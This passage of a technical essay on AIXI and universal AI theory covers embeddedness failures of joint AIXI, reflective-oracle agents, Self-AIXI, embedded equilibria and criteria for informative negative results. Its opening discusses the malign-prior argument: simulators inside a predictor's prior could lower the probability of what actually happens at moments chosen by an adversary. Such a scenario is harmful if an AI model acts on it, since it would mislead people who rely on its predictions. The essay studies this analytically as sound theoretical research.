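The damage to a pure predictor is limited. If the real world is deterministic and its shortest program has 1,000 bits, the predictor's total log loss is at most 693 nats. It loses at least 2.3 nats each time the simulators reduce the probability of what actually happens to 10% or less, so this can happen at most about 300 times. The commenter suggested that the simulators could keep their combined weight indefinitely by starting new simulations after each one that did not interfere. This can't continue forever in a deterministic world, because the total weight of all the departures still to come is the remainder of a finite sum, and that remainder shrinks to zero. But the process may take an extremely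 long time, and 300 errors at moments chosen by an adversary could be disastrous.

An agent has no such protection, because the malign hypotheses may concern actions that it never takes, in which case they work like a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter chose a machine to make AIXI fail, but Christiano's argument suggests that ordinary machines might also give such hypotheses considerable weight. If someone proved this, the dogmatic prior would seem less like a special case.

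Even then, the first premise would apply to AIXI's actions. AIXI can stop exploring too early even if its prior contains no simulators, so one would still have to show that it acts well once the simulators' hypotheses are gone.

### When the agent predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried to formalize worries about agents embedded in their environment as theorems. In the post announcing the paper, Wyeth explains that they wrote it because a search had found no solid formal proof that AIXI fails as such an agent.

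A variant called *joint AIXI* uses Solomonoff's distribution to predict actions and percepts as one sequence. This lets the agent consider the possibility that the same laws produce both. But a hypothesis also gains weight for predicting the agent's actions, even if it predicts the percepts badly.

In one example environment, the reward always equals the action, which is either 0 or 1. One hypothesis predicts every reward perfectly but gives each action a probability of 0.5. Another predicts every action with certainty but gives the correct reward a probability of only 0.6. If an agent counts its own actions as evidence, each step multiplies the weight of the first hypothesis by 0.5 and that of the second by 0.6. If they start with equal weights, the second is about 9,100 times as probable after 50 steps. Ordinary AIXI does not count its actions as evidence, so each step multiplies the weights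 by 1 and 0.6 instead, and the first hypothesis becomes the more probable one.

If some program can generate the actions, the full universal class also contains a hypothesis that predicts both actions and rewards perfectly, so a lasting failure requires incomputable actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that such a failure is possible in this environment. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the actual rewards goes to zero, so its total log loss grows without limit. They adapted the proof from a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. For ordinary AIXI, the probability of the actual rewards stays above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are.

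The objection about weak guarantees does not apply to this result, since ordinary AIXI is proven to predict well in the same environment and joint AIXI's mixture lacks that guarantee. The agent's own actions are incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter remark that it is hard to find any useful guarantees on them, so they assume that an adversary picks the actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence that defeats its own predictions, so the result does not establish that joint AIXI would fail in practice.

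Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy. Solomonoff's distribution is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one. Rescaling them at each step so that they add up to one makes the predictions converge in every deterministic environment, for any sequence of actions, as long as the environment keeps producing percepts. The failure in a deterministic environment therefore requires both joint prediction and the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling helps in the same way when the environment is random, but the question remains open.

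### Agents among their own hypotheses

Other variants restore realizability by widening the class until it contains agents like the learner. The main tool is the reflective oracle, which AIQI also needs. The oracle answers whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then output the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and either answer is allowed when the probability equals the threshold.

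Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a reflective oracle to build a version of AIXI that is at the same level of computability as its environments. Its hypotheses now include its own actions, so the usual convergence of predictions applies. Wyeth and Hutter add that one reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program with access to random bits can approximate the agent. They consider this version excellent and perhaps underrated. It is seriously limited because it still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear what we could learn from it about an agent that improves itself. There is also no single natural oracle, because different ones may answer the borderline questions differently.

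Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its later actions and chooses only the next action to maximise expected reward. Catt and colleagues proved that it converges to AIXI if its class of policies contains an optimal one. Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective oracles make this condition easy to satisfy. Self-AIXI assumes that its policy and its environment are independent, so its actions are not evidence about the world. An agent that converges to AIXI also inherits AIXI's reluctance to explore.

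*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does not assume this independence. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because a program can describe their common features once. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, which may contain other agents.

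This can change what the agent does. Suppose two agents play a game with the payoffs of Soares's second game, but now either can exploit the other. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector receives 3 while the other receives 0. If the other's choice is fixed, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. But suppose the agent believes that, whichever choice it makes, the other will make the same one with probability q. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3 × (1 − q), so cooperating is better if q exceeds 3/4.

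The paper's main result about behaviour is that such agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to those of others. The result requires the true universe to have positive prior weight, which the paper ensures with reflective oracles.

The equilibrium is only subjective, so an agent in it may hold false beliefs about actions that nobody takes, just as AIXI may be wrong about an arm it never pulls. These variants give self-modelling agents a reliable standard for prediction, but they do not eliminate traps or premature caution.

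Wyeth and Hutter also mention a more radical model by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is just a set of bits on the tape of the computer that runs the universe. This model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. Their doubt resembles the complaint about AIXI's own, less general setting.

### A test for negative results

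Wyeth regards AIXI's failures as a reason to study the model more closely. Wyeth thinks many criticisms of AIXI are roughly correct but too informal to show what causes the problem. Researchers in computational complexity often turn an obstacle into a theorem about which methods cannot work and why. A precise account of where AIXI fails might likewise show which obstacles any theory of embedded agents must overcome. For example, Wyeth would like a proof that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves, and an account of the smallest change that would let them do so.

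The work on joint AIXI supports this position, since the attempt to prove a vague criticism led to a specific cause and a partial remedy. But it succeeded because the researchers had a guarantee to start from. A negative result is informative about a condition X if it meets three requirements:

1. Without X, the agent provably reaches some standard in a stated class of environments.
2. With X, it provably falls short of that standard.
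3. With X, some other agent still reaches it.

The last requirement distinguishes a defect in the agent from a standard that no agent can meet. The proof about μ₁ and μ₂ does not satisfy it, but is still valuable as a limit on all agents. Orseau's theorem satisfies the requirements if X is acting on a fixed prior without extra exploration. AIXI does not achieve weak asymptotic optimality in deterministic computable environments, while Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which adds bursts of exploration, achieves it under geometric discounting.

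A small change to Soares's second game would also pass. In the first version, Omega has no thermometer and always cooperates. A simple bandit learner that makes the long calculation in every round soon learns that exploiting gives 3, and it has almost no regret. In the second version, Omega has the thermometer and its rule. The same learner is always hot, so it receives 1 per round. Another learner, which treats the calculation as an optional action, learns to skip it and cooperate, which gives 2. The first learner's loss of 1 per round then comes from the thermometer and its own inability to stop calculating, and the proof requires only a few actions instead of the class of all computable environments.
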